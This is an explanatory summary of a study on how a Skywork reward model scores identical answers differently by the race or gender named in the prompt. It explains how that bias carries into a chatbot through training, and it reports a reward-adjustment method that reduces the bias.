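The cleanest test of social bias keeps the answer the same and changes only a word or two in the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. For this test, they used requests where the difference shouldn't matter, such as cooking instructions, and had a Skywork reward model score the same answers under both prompts.

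| Change in the prompt | Average rise in score | Share of comparisons where the score rose | Rise for answers written to the white or male prompt | Rise for answers written to the Black or female prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black to white | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Female to male | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same answer usually scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues explain that this average rise has no effect on the training method they used, because the method compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Adding 0.24 to the score of every answer for white users would therefore not change what the chatbot learns.

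The last two columns are the most concerning. Changing the prompt from Black to white raised the scores of answers written for the white prompt by 0.18 more than those of answers written for the Black prompt. For gender, the difference was 0.29. The reward model therefore favours answers that fit the group named in the prompt, even when the group is irrelevant, so a chatbot can score higher by treating the groups differently. In the idealised formula for the last stage of training, with k = 10, a shift of 0.18 in the score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of one over the other by about six (e^1.8).

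Demir and colleagues started with a chatbot trained only on conversations that never mentioned people. It treated people of different races and genders much alike but wasn't very helpful. Training it with the reward model made it more helpful and more biased. Its yes-or-no decisions differed more by race and gender, and AI judges found more stereotypes, changes of tone and unwanted remarks about race or gender in its written answers.

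This is strong evidence that one widely used reward model passes a social bias on to chatbots. It doesn't show whether broader feedback would reduce that bias, because AI models labelled most of Skywork's data and nobody varied the pool of contributors. There is also reason to doubt that adding contributors would be enough to remove the bias. People compare two answers to one prompt, so their choices never show directly whether an answer that suits a white user should suit a Black user equally well, and a larger pool would supply more comparisons of the same kind.

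Demir and colleagues instead changed how the reward model's scores are used. Their best method takes the answers written for each group, swaps words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, and scores both sets under the same prompt. It then adjusts the rewards to close any gap between the two averages. The resulting chatbot was about as helpful as one trained the ordinary way, and the judges rated it as treating the groups more evenly than chatbots trained with the other methods tested. But it was still more biased than the chatbot had been before the reward model influenced it.
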